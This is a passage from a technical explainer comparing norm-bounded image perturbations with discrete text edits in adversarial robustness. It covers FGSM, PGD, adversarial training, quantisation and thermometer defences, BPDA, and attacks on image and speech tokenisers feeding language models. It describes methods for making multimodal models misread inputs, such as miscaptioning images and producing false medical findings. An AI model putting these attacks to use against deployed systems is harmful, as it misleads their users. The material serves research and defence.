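# Norm-bounded image perturbations and discrete text perturbations: how far the analogy holds in adversarial robustness

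## What a norm ball is and what it does for image research

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph with an added pattern that is too faint for people to notice but makes the model return a different label. Adversarial robustness is the study of such inputs and of models that withstand them. Much of the field developed through work on images, where researchers settled early on a simple rule that the attacker may change every pixel, but each one only by a tiny amount. Text has no such rule, because an attacker changes a sentence by swapping letters or by deleting or adding words, and a word can't be changed by a small percentage as a pixel value can. How much of the image research carries over to text depends on what purpose the pixel rule served in that research.

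### Norms and the ball

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers here are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for every label from the input. They return the label with the highest score. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

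Call the original image x and the list of 3,072 changes δ. A norm boils δ down to one number for its size, and three of them come up constantly:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ².
- ℓ0 is the count of values that change at all. (Strictly this is no norm, since doubling δ does not double it, but the name has stuck.)

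The norm ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most ε. It is one example of a perturbation set, the set of inputs an attacker may substitute for a given original. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the most common choice for CIFAR-10. With this choice, an attacker may change a stored value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. The change is hard to see, but with 17 options for each of an image's 3,072 values, the ball holds around 10^3,780 images, too many to check one by one.

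The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Moving every value in an image by the full 8 levels puts it at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, more than three times the radius of 0.5 that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives for the standard ℓ2 benchmark. But that ℓ2 ball lets an attacker shift one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ rule forbids. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also notes that training on ℓ∞ examples alone gives only limited robustness under other measures.

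### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic explanation. A simple linear classifier multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes that score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the score most by moving every value the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. None of the changes cancel, so if the weights have average absolute value m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

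With weights of size 0.01, ε = 0.031 and n = 3,072, the score shifts by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.95, though each value contributes only 0.00031. If the score measures the right label's lead over a wrong one, this shift erases any lead below 0.95. The shift grows with the number of values in the image, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the average shift is zero and the typical size of a shift is ε × m × √n, about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A network trained on images with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images. Training on adversarial images reduced the error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

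An attacker can approximate a deep network locally as a weighted sum. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how fast the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the signs of the gradient in place of the signs of the weights and changes the image in a single step to x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

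Researchers disagree about whether linearity causes adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise that a network is linear near an input and found the opposite. The original and adversarial images lie in different linear regions, and the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Salvatore and colleagues offer a competing geometric explanation. They measured the set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class and found that it fills roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class fill about 20 at most. Almost any image is therefore a short distance from one that the network assigns to almost any other class.

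The 2019 result refutes the literal version of the linear account. The sum above still holds in a weaker form, since the gradient only has to be a decent guide over a distance of ε, and the success of gradient attacks suggests that it usually is. On either account, the vulnerability comes from the large number of input values.

### Attacking and training inside the ball

A single step is a crude attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard one. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the network and its weights.

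1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values.
3. Move each value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball, then return to step 2.

Projection moves a point outside the ball to the nearest allowed point. For the ℓ∞ ball, this only requires clipping each value independently. If a value started at 100 and can change by at most 8, a step that takes it from 107 to 109 is clipped to 108. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes for the one-step attack.

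PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

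Adversarial training uses the attack as a defence. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Formally, it seeks weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the right label and the maximum is over every δ in the ball. PGD searches for that maximum, and the usual weight updates then reduce the average.

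The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, networks trained on one-step examples learned to resist only those examples and remained vulnerable to PGD. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing time as a normal training step.

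On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry's network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

### How robust the best networks are

Those falling figures show why robust accuracy is hard to measure. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. No attack can establish this share, because an attack that fails may have missed a perturbation that the network misclassifies. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it can drop whenever someone builds a better attack.

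RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tries to avoid overstating robustness by running AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every entry and recording any lower accuracy that a tailored attack achieves. It lists a network from the Mądry paper at 44.04% accuracy under attack, which is a respectable result. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

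The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard reached 65.87% by October 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, so progress has slowed a great deal. An ordinary undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The network that reached 73.71%, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean accuracy and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026, and Bunzel's survey of July 2026 found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

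Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, at 75.28%. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operation to an already trained network to damp small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench lists it at 73.10% after an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, and this lower figure changes the leaderboard's order.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail the best undefended classifier, which scores 99.50%, by an average of 5.85 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the top entry's accuracy under attack is at most 44.78%. Fast training methods do worse than the leaders even on CIFAR-10. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported 50.45% for a small network trained this way, at the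 same bound of 8/255.

More computing power probably wouldn't fix this with the training methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. A better training method could change that estimate. Still, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness in norm balls a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and the leaderboard results are consistent with that.

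### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

Before a neural network processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are units from a finite vocabulary. Tokens may be characters, pieces of words or whole words. Each token has a number that serves only as a label, so tokens 100 and 101 may be unrelated, unlike pixel values 100 and 101, which differ slightly in brightness.

A one-hot vector is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the position of the token it represents and 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart in the ℓ2 norm and 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ ball around one token therefore contains no other token if ε is below 1 and the whole vocabulary once ε reaches 1, so no radius includes some of the other tokens but not all of them.

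The network then replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training and stored in a table. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so distance is again a rough measure of similarity. But the table has only one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so nearly every point in a ball around an embedding corresponds to no token and can't be entered as text.

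Pixels are also discrete, with 256 levels each, but the levels are ordered and close together. An attacker can therefore compute with fractional values and round at the end, which usually weakens the attack only a little. The distinction between images and text is not perfectly sharp, since some image models also use tokens from a finite list, and one image defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a binary vector that preserves the order of the levels.

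### What the ball is for

For image researchers the ball does three jobs at once, which is easy to overlook because one short formula covers them all.

An attack only counts if the original label still applies, and people can't relabel every image in a norm ball. Researchers instead keep the radius small and assume that the label stays correct. Rando and colleagues call the norm a proxy for visual similarity, and treat robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. The radius has to stay small because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. Even at a radius of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about a tenth of the images AutoAttack produced against their best network no longer fit their labels.

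The ball is also easy to search. The gradient gives a direction at every point, and if a step leads outside the ball, projection brings it back with one comparison per value. Every point on the straight line between two allowed images is also allowed, up to rounding. PGD as described above requires both projection and these intermediate points.

Finally, a shared ε makes results comparable. Two laboratories that both report accuracy at 8/255 have tested against the same set of perturbations, so a leaderboard can meaningfully rank their models. Fixing ε also gives mathematicians a precise statement to prove, that no image within ε of a given image changes the label. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. For one small network on RobustBench the two bounds are close, with 32.24% of images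 proved robust and 32.64% surviving AutoAttack. The network's clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the top entry.

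## Coarsening images: quantisation, thermometer encoding and learned tokens

The norm ball around a small photograph holds some 10^3,780 images. Several defences try to reduce that number by coarsening the input before the network processes it, so that many slightly different images become identical. Enough coarsening would make an image rather like text, a sequence of symbols from a finite list with no values between them. Researchers have tried rounding, binary codes for pixel values and tokens learned by a neural network. None of these alone has been very robust against an attacker who knows about it.

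### Rounding pixel values

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed the simplest version, colour-depth reduction. It is a form of quantisation, which means rounding a pixel value to one of a few levels. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, a program multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. Four bits give 16 levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/15.

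A stored value of 100 is 0.392 on that scale. Fifteen times 0.392 is 5.88, so the value rounds to 6/15. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can change it to any stored value from 92 to 108. Of those 17 values, 92 and 93 round to 5/15 and the rest round to 6/15.

People can hardly tell a 4-bit photograph from the original, and the network needs no retraining. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Xu and colleagues used fell from 94.84% to 93.11% accuracy on clean images.

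Xu and colleagues attacked the network in eleven ways, each on 100 photographs, and rounded the resulting images afterwards, so the attacks took no account of the rounding. Rounding raised overall accuracy from 2.27% to 44.82%, but the gain varied widely between attacks. Against an ℓ2 attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change, accuracy rose from 0% to 84%. Against the fast gradient sign method it rose only from 15% to 21%, and against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount it stayed at 10% or below. This pattern makes sense because an attack that stops at the smallest sufficient change leaves the image only just misclassified, so almost any disturbance will undo it.

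Rounding looked far better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where reducing each pixel to a single bit raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against one ℓ∞ attack. Most pixels in a scanned digit are close to black or white. With a cutoff at 0.5, a change of 0.30 can't move a pixel across the cutoff if its value started below 0.20 or above 0.80. Photographs have values throughout the range, so many pixels will be close to a cutoff wherever the cutoffs are placed. Defences that cluster pixel values have the same problem on complex images.

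Xu and colleagues advised against relying on rounding alone, because an attacker facing one-bit rounding could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look plain grey to a person, but rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They instead proposed a detector that runs the network on both the original and the coarsened image and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ a lot. A version that combined rounding with two blurring filters caught about 85% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, again from attackers who didn't know about the detector.

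He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested attackers who took the defence into account. They used a crude attack on colour-depth reduction. They ran an ordinary optimiser, checked after each step whether the network misclassified the rounded image, restarted from random points, and kept the success closest to the original. The attack worked on every image they tried, with colour depth reduced to 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10. They also evaded a detector that combined rounding with blurring.

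The attacker did have to change the images more. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 distance rose from 0.214 to 0.945. On MNIST it rose from 1.38 to 3.86 with one bit, but only to 1.69 with two and 1.43 with three. The CIFAR-10 result does not establish partial protection, even though 0.945 lies outside the radius of 0.5 in the standard ℓ2 benchmark. An average from a crude attack is only an upper bound on the change an attacker needs, and He and colleagues call changes of this size imperceptible.

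### What sixteen levels leave an attacker

Rounding gives so little protection because, by a rough count, an attacker can still change the rounded level of values across most of the range. Sixteen levels have 15 cutoffs between them, spaced 1/15, or about 0.067, apart. With ε = 0.031, an attacker can push a value across a cutoff if the value lies within 0.031 of it on either side, so each cutoff has a zone of width 0.062 around it. The zones don't overlap, so together they cover 15 × 0.062 = 0.93 of the range.

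So if pixel values are spread evenly, 93% of them can cross into a neighbouring level. (Levels with cutoffs at multiples of 1/16 give the same figure.) In a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2,857 of the 3,072 values. Each of these has two possible levels, so the attacker can produce about 2^2857, or 10^860, distinct rounded images. This is a tiny fraction of the original 10^3,780, but it is still far too many for a defender to check, and the attacker needs only one that works.

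The count overstates how much rounding helps, because a value that crosses a cutoff moves a whole level, or 0.067, which is more than twice what ε allows. In the weighted sum from the linear account of adversarial examples, about 46.5% of the values can cross a cutoff in the direction that raises the score. Each moves by 1/15, so the average movement is 0.465 × 1/15 = 0.031.

That is exactly ε, so the score still shifts by about 0.95, as it did without rounding. The average change doesn't depend on the number of levels. With 8 levels, fewer values can cross, but each crossing is larger, and the average is again 0.031.

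This is only a guide, because a deep network is not a weighted sum and real pixel values are not spread evenly. But it fits the results. On photographs, rounding helps mainly against attackers who ignore it, while on MNIST, where pixel values are far from the cutoff, it forces attackers to make much larger changes.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Thermometer Encoding* that rounding a pixel value can defend a network only by discarding information. The network still receives one number per value and multiplies it by the same weight whatever the level. Encoding replaces the number with a vector, so the network applies different weights to different levels.

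The simplest code is a one-hot vector with its 1 at the position of the level. A thermometer code has a 1 for every cutoff that the pixel value exceeds. With l levels, digit k is 1 if the value is above k/l and 0 otherwise. Here are three pixel values at ten levels, with the thermometer digits in the order that Athalye and colleagues use:

| Pixel value | Middle of its level | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
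|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 |

The one-hot codes are all equally far apart, as they are for text. The thermometer codes preserve the order of the levels, so those for 0.66 and 0.92 differ in three digits and those for 0.13 and 0.92 differ in eight.

If the first layer of a network gives a pixel value the weight w, then after rounding the pixel contributes w times its level, so its contribution is linear in the level. With a one-hot code, a pixel at level j contributes wⱼ, and training can set w₆ and w₇ independently. A language model does the same when it looks up a token's row in its embedding table. With a thermometer code, a pixel with j ones contributes w₁ + w₂ + … + wⱼ, so each cutoff adds its own step and neighbouring levels share most of their weights. Either code lets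 the network's response to brightness bend or jump, which isn't possible with a single weight.

Goodfellow, who had proposed the linear account, also co-wrote the paper on thermometer encoding, which was designed to break that linearity.

The attacker's options stay the same, however. Codes correspond one-to-one with levels, so 16 levels still leave about 2^2857 distinct encoded images, and any benefit beyond that of rounding must come from how the network processes them.

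Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training, using an attack designed for the encoded pixels. They reported that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.00% to 79.16%. The 50.00% matches the accuracy of Mądry's network under seven steps of PGD. If the 79.16% had held up, the 2018 thermometer network would still rank first on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### Obfuscated gradients

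It did not hold. Athalye and colleagues found that the purpose-built attack had been failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but adversarial inputs still exist. Randomness in a defence can cause this by making the gradient differ from run to run, and a very long chain of computations can cause it by making the gradient vanish or explode.

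Thermometer encoding and rounding both remove the gradient that attacks such as PGD use, because their outputs change only in jumps. Each digit of a thermometer code is 0 for pixel values below a cutoff and 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A gradient attack multiplies the slopes along the path from the loss back to the pixel. A single zero makes the whole product zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to move the pixel.

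Athalye and colleagues solve this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies slopes from the loss back to the image. In BPDA, the attacker leaves the forward pass as the defender built it and replaces the flat function with a smooth substitute only in the backward pass.

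For rounding, the substitute can be the identity function, since a rounded image is close to the original. The attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one, as if rounding had a slope of 1. This special case is called the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues used it to get past colour-depth reduction on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

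For thermometer codes, Athalye and colleagues replaced digit k in the backward pass with min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which is zero up to the cutoff and then rises with a slope of 1. With ten levels (l = 10), a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds six cutoffs, so only six digits pass gradients back to the pixel. The resulting direction is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial images. When they used the smooth substitute in the forward pass as well, the attack became many times less effective, presumably because it was then optimising against a network that differed from the real one.

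A thermometer network without adversarial training had kept 50% accuracy under the purpose-built attack. BPDA reduced this to 0% at ε = 0.031 and to 1% at about half that radius, no better than an undefended network. For the adversarially trained thermometer network, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported 80% accuracy, then reduced it to 30%. In the same study, Mądry's adversarially trained network, which uses no thermometer encoding, kept 47%.

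Thermometer encoding appears to have made adversarial training worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. If they are right, a thermometer network trained against BPDA might do better than 30%, though their experiment doesn't show by how much. The 0% result is harder to explain this way, and it shows that the encoding by itself added no measurable robustness.

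The original results included a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. Buckman and colleagues also tested the defended network on images made against a different, adversarially trained network, which an attacker can do without any access to the defended one. These transferred images reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under the white-box attack. A white-box attacker can use transferred images too, so the true white-box accuracy could not have been above 67%.

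Athalye and colleagues list several other symptoms of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- Random sampling turns up adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on the size of the change.
- A larger ε brings no more successful attacks.

### Learned image tokens

Colour-depth reduction and thermometer codes treat each pixel separately and use fixed cutoffs. A learned image tokeniser coarsens the whole picture instead, and training determines how. Such tokenisers let a language model handle pictures in the same format as text. They work in three steps:

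1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the image x into T embeddings h₁, …, h_T.
2. A quantiser compares each embedding with a codebook, a finite list of vectors also learned in training, and picks the nearest one.
3. The index of that codebook vector becomes the token. Later models look up the vector by its index.

TiTok, one of these tokenisers, represents a 256 × 256 image with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 vectors. Each token takes 13 bits, so the image shrinks from nearly 1.6 million bits to 1,664, whereas four-bit colour only halves its size. If discarding information were enough to protect a network, TiTok would be extremely hard to attack.

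A discrete image tokeniser's output looks like text, but the attacker still perturbs the pixels that enter the encoder, inside the usual norm ball. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic test of such attacks. Its main attack searches the ball for the δ that moves the embeddings furthest from their original values, measured by the sum of ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖² over all the embeddings. The attacker needs no labels, no codebook and no access to the model that uses the tokens.

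They also ran AutoAttack on complete classifiers, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the quantiser. The estimator is an obvious choice because developers already use it to train the tokenisers. Without it, no gradient would reach the encoder.

UniTok, a larger tokeniser that uses eight codebooks at once, correctly classified 99.2% of clean images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255 and to 7.1% under the label-free attack. The accuracy of FuseLIP, a model built on TiTok, fell from 93.6% to 2.6%. The radius of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, but the attacker can change 64 times as many values.

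The attacker can also choose what the model mistakes an image for. Bhagwatkar and colleagues perturbed one photograph so that its embeddings moved closer to those of another, and a language model that used UniTok then captioned a train at a station as a panda in a zoo. They did not use the language model to craft the perturbation.

As a defence, they retrained the encoder using adversarial training without labels, and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. For each training image, they ran the label-free attack against the current encoder, then adjusted its weights to bring the attacked image's embeddings back to those the original encoder gave the clean image. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack.

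| UniTok encoder | Imagenette, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned at 4/255 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuned at 12/255 | 95.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 |

On ten easy classes, fine-tuning restores most of the lost accuracy and barely lowers clean accuracy. With all thousand ImageNet classes, it restores less than half at 2/255, and fine-tuning at a larger radius lowers clean accuracy considerably. The benefit carries over to other tasks. On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, a language model with the original UniTok scored 73.2% on clean images and 14.4% under attack at 2/255. With the encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, it scored 67.4% on clean images and 50.5% under attack.

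On TiTok, ordinary adversarial training of a whole classifier with labels reached 79.4% accuracy under attack on Imagenette, the task it trained for, compared with 64.4% for the label-free method. But it made the tokeniser much worse at a retrieval task with clean images, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 31.8%, compared with 58.0% for the label-free method.

### How many tokens change, and how far they move

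Counting changed symbols reveals very little about an attack on image tokens, though it is a natural way to measure an attack on text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted how many of TiTok's 128 tokens changed under the label-free attack at 4/255. The average was about 127 when the attack succeeded and 125 or 126, depending on the version of TiTok, when it failed.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, isolated the cause with two attacks on MedITok, a tokeniser that has the same architecture as UniTok and was trained on medical images. Both attacks push each embedding towards the nearest boundary where its token changes. One attack's objective gives no further reward once the embedding crosses that boundary, while the other keeps pushing the embedding beyond it.

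Both attacks changed about 99% of the tokens. The measure of damage was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that took the tokens directly as input had an AUC of 0.919 on clean images, 0.868 under the attack that stopped at the boundary, and 0.239 under the attack that kept going.

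The same thing happened with LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that uses MedITok. At a larger radius, both attacks changed practically all the tokens, yet 98% of the model's answers were still correct under one attack and only 1% under the other, which in some cases made it report advanced eye disease in a healthy retina. The samples were small, with 20 images per dataset for LLaVA-Med and up to 256 for the classifiers, but differences this large are clear without precise estimates.

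A likely explanation is that nearby codebook vectors have nearly the same effect on the model that receives them. Replacing one with its neighbour is then much like moving a pixel by one level, but a count of changed indices treats it the same as replacing one with a distant vector. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results with two attack objectives also support this explanation. The smaller FuseLIP model kept 37.8% accuracy at 4/255 when the objective measured distance between embeddings before quantisation, and 50.2% when it measured distance between codebook vectors after quantisation.

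The damage from an attack also depends on how a system uses the tokens. Loughzali and colleagues ran another attack, this time using labels. When a decoder turned the tokens back into an image for a classifier, AUC fell to 0.013 or less on all four tokenisers they tested. Classifiers that read the tokens directly kept an AUC between 0.74 and 0.78 under the same attack. A robustness figure for a tokeniser therefore means little without a description of the system that uses its tokens.

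Loughzali and colleagues also found limits to fine-tuning. A fine-tuned encoder kept an average AUC of at least 0.80 against the kind of attack it had trained on, but when they used BPDA to attack the decoder and classifier as well, AUC fell to about zero for every tokeniser with a learned codebook. This is a serious concern, but it doesn't overturn the UniTok figures. Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 images, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the whole ImageNet training set of over a million, and the 92.1% for UniTok already comes from an attack that uses the straight-through estimator.

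One of the February results deserves more suspicion. After fine-tuning at 8/255 or above, the label-free attack at 4/255 changed none of TiTok's 128 tokens on average. But the attack may be getting stuck. Against UniTok fine-tuned at 8/255, it left accuracy on Imagenette at 97.4% at both 2/255 and 4/255, and Athalye and colleagues list damage that doesn't grow with ε as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 91.5% and 82.7% at those two values of ε, so its figures are safer to use.

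### Why a quantiser behind an encoder does not limit the attacker

Each codebook vector has a cell, the region of embeddings closer to it than to any other codebook vector. If a perturbation leaves an embedding in its cell, the token stays the same and quantisation removes the perturbation completely. If r is the distance from the embedding to the edge of its cell, and L is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch a change in the image, then the token cannot change as long as L × ε is less than r.

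Rounding pixels involves no encoder, so L is 1. With 16 levels and ε = 0.031, an attacker can move a pixel by at most one level. With an encoder, L can be very large, because ordinary training rewards accuracy and doesn't limit L. The attacker can then move an embedding across many cells.

The weighted sum shows where the stretching comes from. If one coordinate of an embedding is such a sum, again with weights of size 0.01, the shift of 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 image becomes about 61 for a 256 × 256 image, which has 196,608 values. Real encoders keep their weights in better proportion to the number of inputs, but the small changes still add up before the quantiser acts, and the total is too large to round away.

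The type of quantiser seems to matter less. One of the four tokenisers that Loughzali and colleagues tested has no codebook and rounds each coordinate of the embedding to fixed levels, which is colour-depth reduction applied after an encoder. With a decoder and classifier after it, the attack with labels reduced its AUC from 0.847 to 0.000. It was more robust than MedITok to the label-free attack, but it was also the least accurate of the four on clean images when a classifier took the tokens directly as input.

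Speech tokenisers work in the same way on recordings. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) traced how a perturbation grows through an encoder, layer by layer. They changed each value of the waveform by at most 8/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, and compared the internal signals for clean and perturbed speech by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In HuBERT, a speech encoder, the similarity was 0.881 at the first layer and 0.079 at the last. In Whisper, another encoder, it was 0.854 at the last layer, so encoders differ in how much they amplify a perturbation.

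The direction of the change mattered more than its energy. The attack made 99.88% of the tokens from one speech tokeniser wrong, compared with 56.12% for random noise of the same energy, which speech recognition mostly survives. The attack is audible, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to the background noise of a café or a street. Listeners still rated the match between the spoken words and the text at 4.32 out of 5.

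In these experiments the quantiser gave no visible protection. A language model recognised spoken commands using embeddings from StableToken, a tokeniser designed to resist noise. With the embeddings from before quantisation, it scored 96.7 on clean speech and 35.0 under attack. With those from after quantisation, both scores were lower, at 91.0 and 27.9.

Quantising the raw waveform, before any encoder, helped only a little. One speech recogniser had a word error rate of 1.4% on clean recordings and 103.9% under attack. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Rounding the waveform reduced the error rate under attack to 73.4%. The most effective clean-up method tested, which uses a generative model to remove the perturbation, reduced it to 21.6%.

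Zhang and colleagues therefore worked on the encoder, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues had done for images. They trained their own tokeniser, ROSETok, to bring its embeddings of noisy speech closer to those Whisper produces for the clean recording, without trying to keep the tokens unchanged. ROSETok scored 62.4 under attack on the spoken-command task, and 77.9 after further training on 2,000 attacked recordings, with 92.7 on clean speech. However, they computed the attack on other encoders, and an attacker who targets ROSETok directly may well do more damage.

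## The edit spaces of text and how distance is measured in them

An attacker targeting an image tokeniser still perturbs the pixels, within a norm ball. In text, the symbols are the input, and the attacker edits them directly. The edit space of a text, or its perturbation set, consists of every string an attacker can reach from it with the permitted number and kinds of edits.

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin et al., 2021) defines x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance d(x, x′) is below a bound. This definition covers both images and text because d can be any distance function that suits the input. Choosing the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of the difference gives the norm ball. For text, the choice of d determines which edits fall within the bound.

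That choice is easy for some discrete inputs because they have a table of exact equivalents, which English lacks. In DNA, three-letter groups called codons encode the building blocks of proteins, and several codons often encode the same one. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore set the distance between two sequences to zero if they encode the same protein, and to infinity otherwise. Their attack replaced 9–10% of the letters without changing any encoded protein, and it cut a network's accuracy at distinguishing between mouse gene segments and scrambled ones from 94.6% to 8.9%.

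### What an attacker may edit

| Edit space | An example from "The film was good" | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | The flim was good | Number of edits, or one typo per word |
| Words from a list | The movie was good | Length of the list, similarity of the words |
| Tokens | The film Tuesday good | Number of tokens replaced, inserted or deleted |
| Paraphrase | It was a good film | A judgement that the meaning is the same |

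Character attacks insert, delete or replace single characters, and some also swap neighbouring ones. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows one typo in every word, provided the first and last letters stay in place. Under this rule, "miserable" can become "misreable". Other studies only allow replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key on the keyboard.

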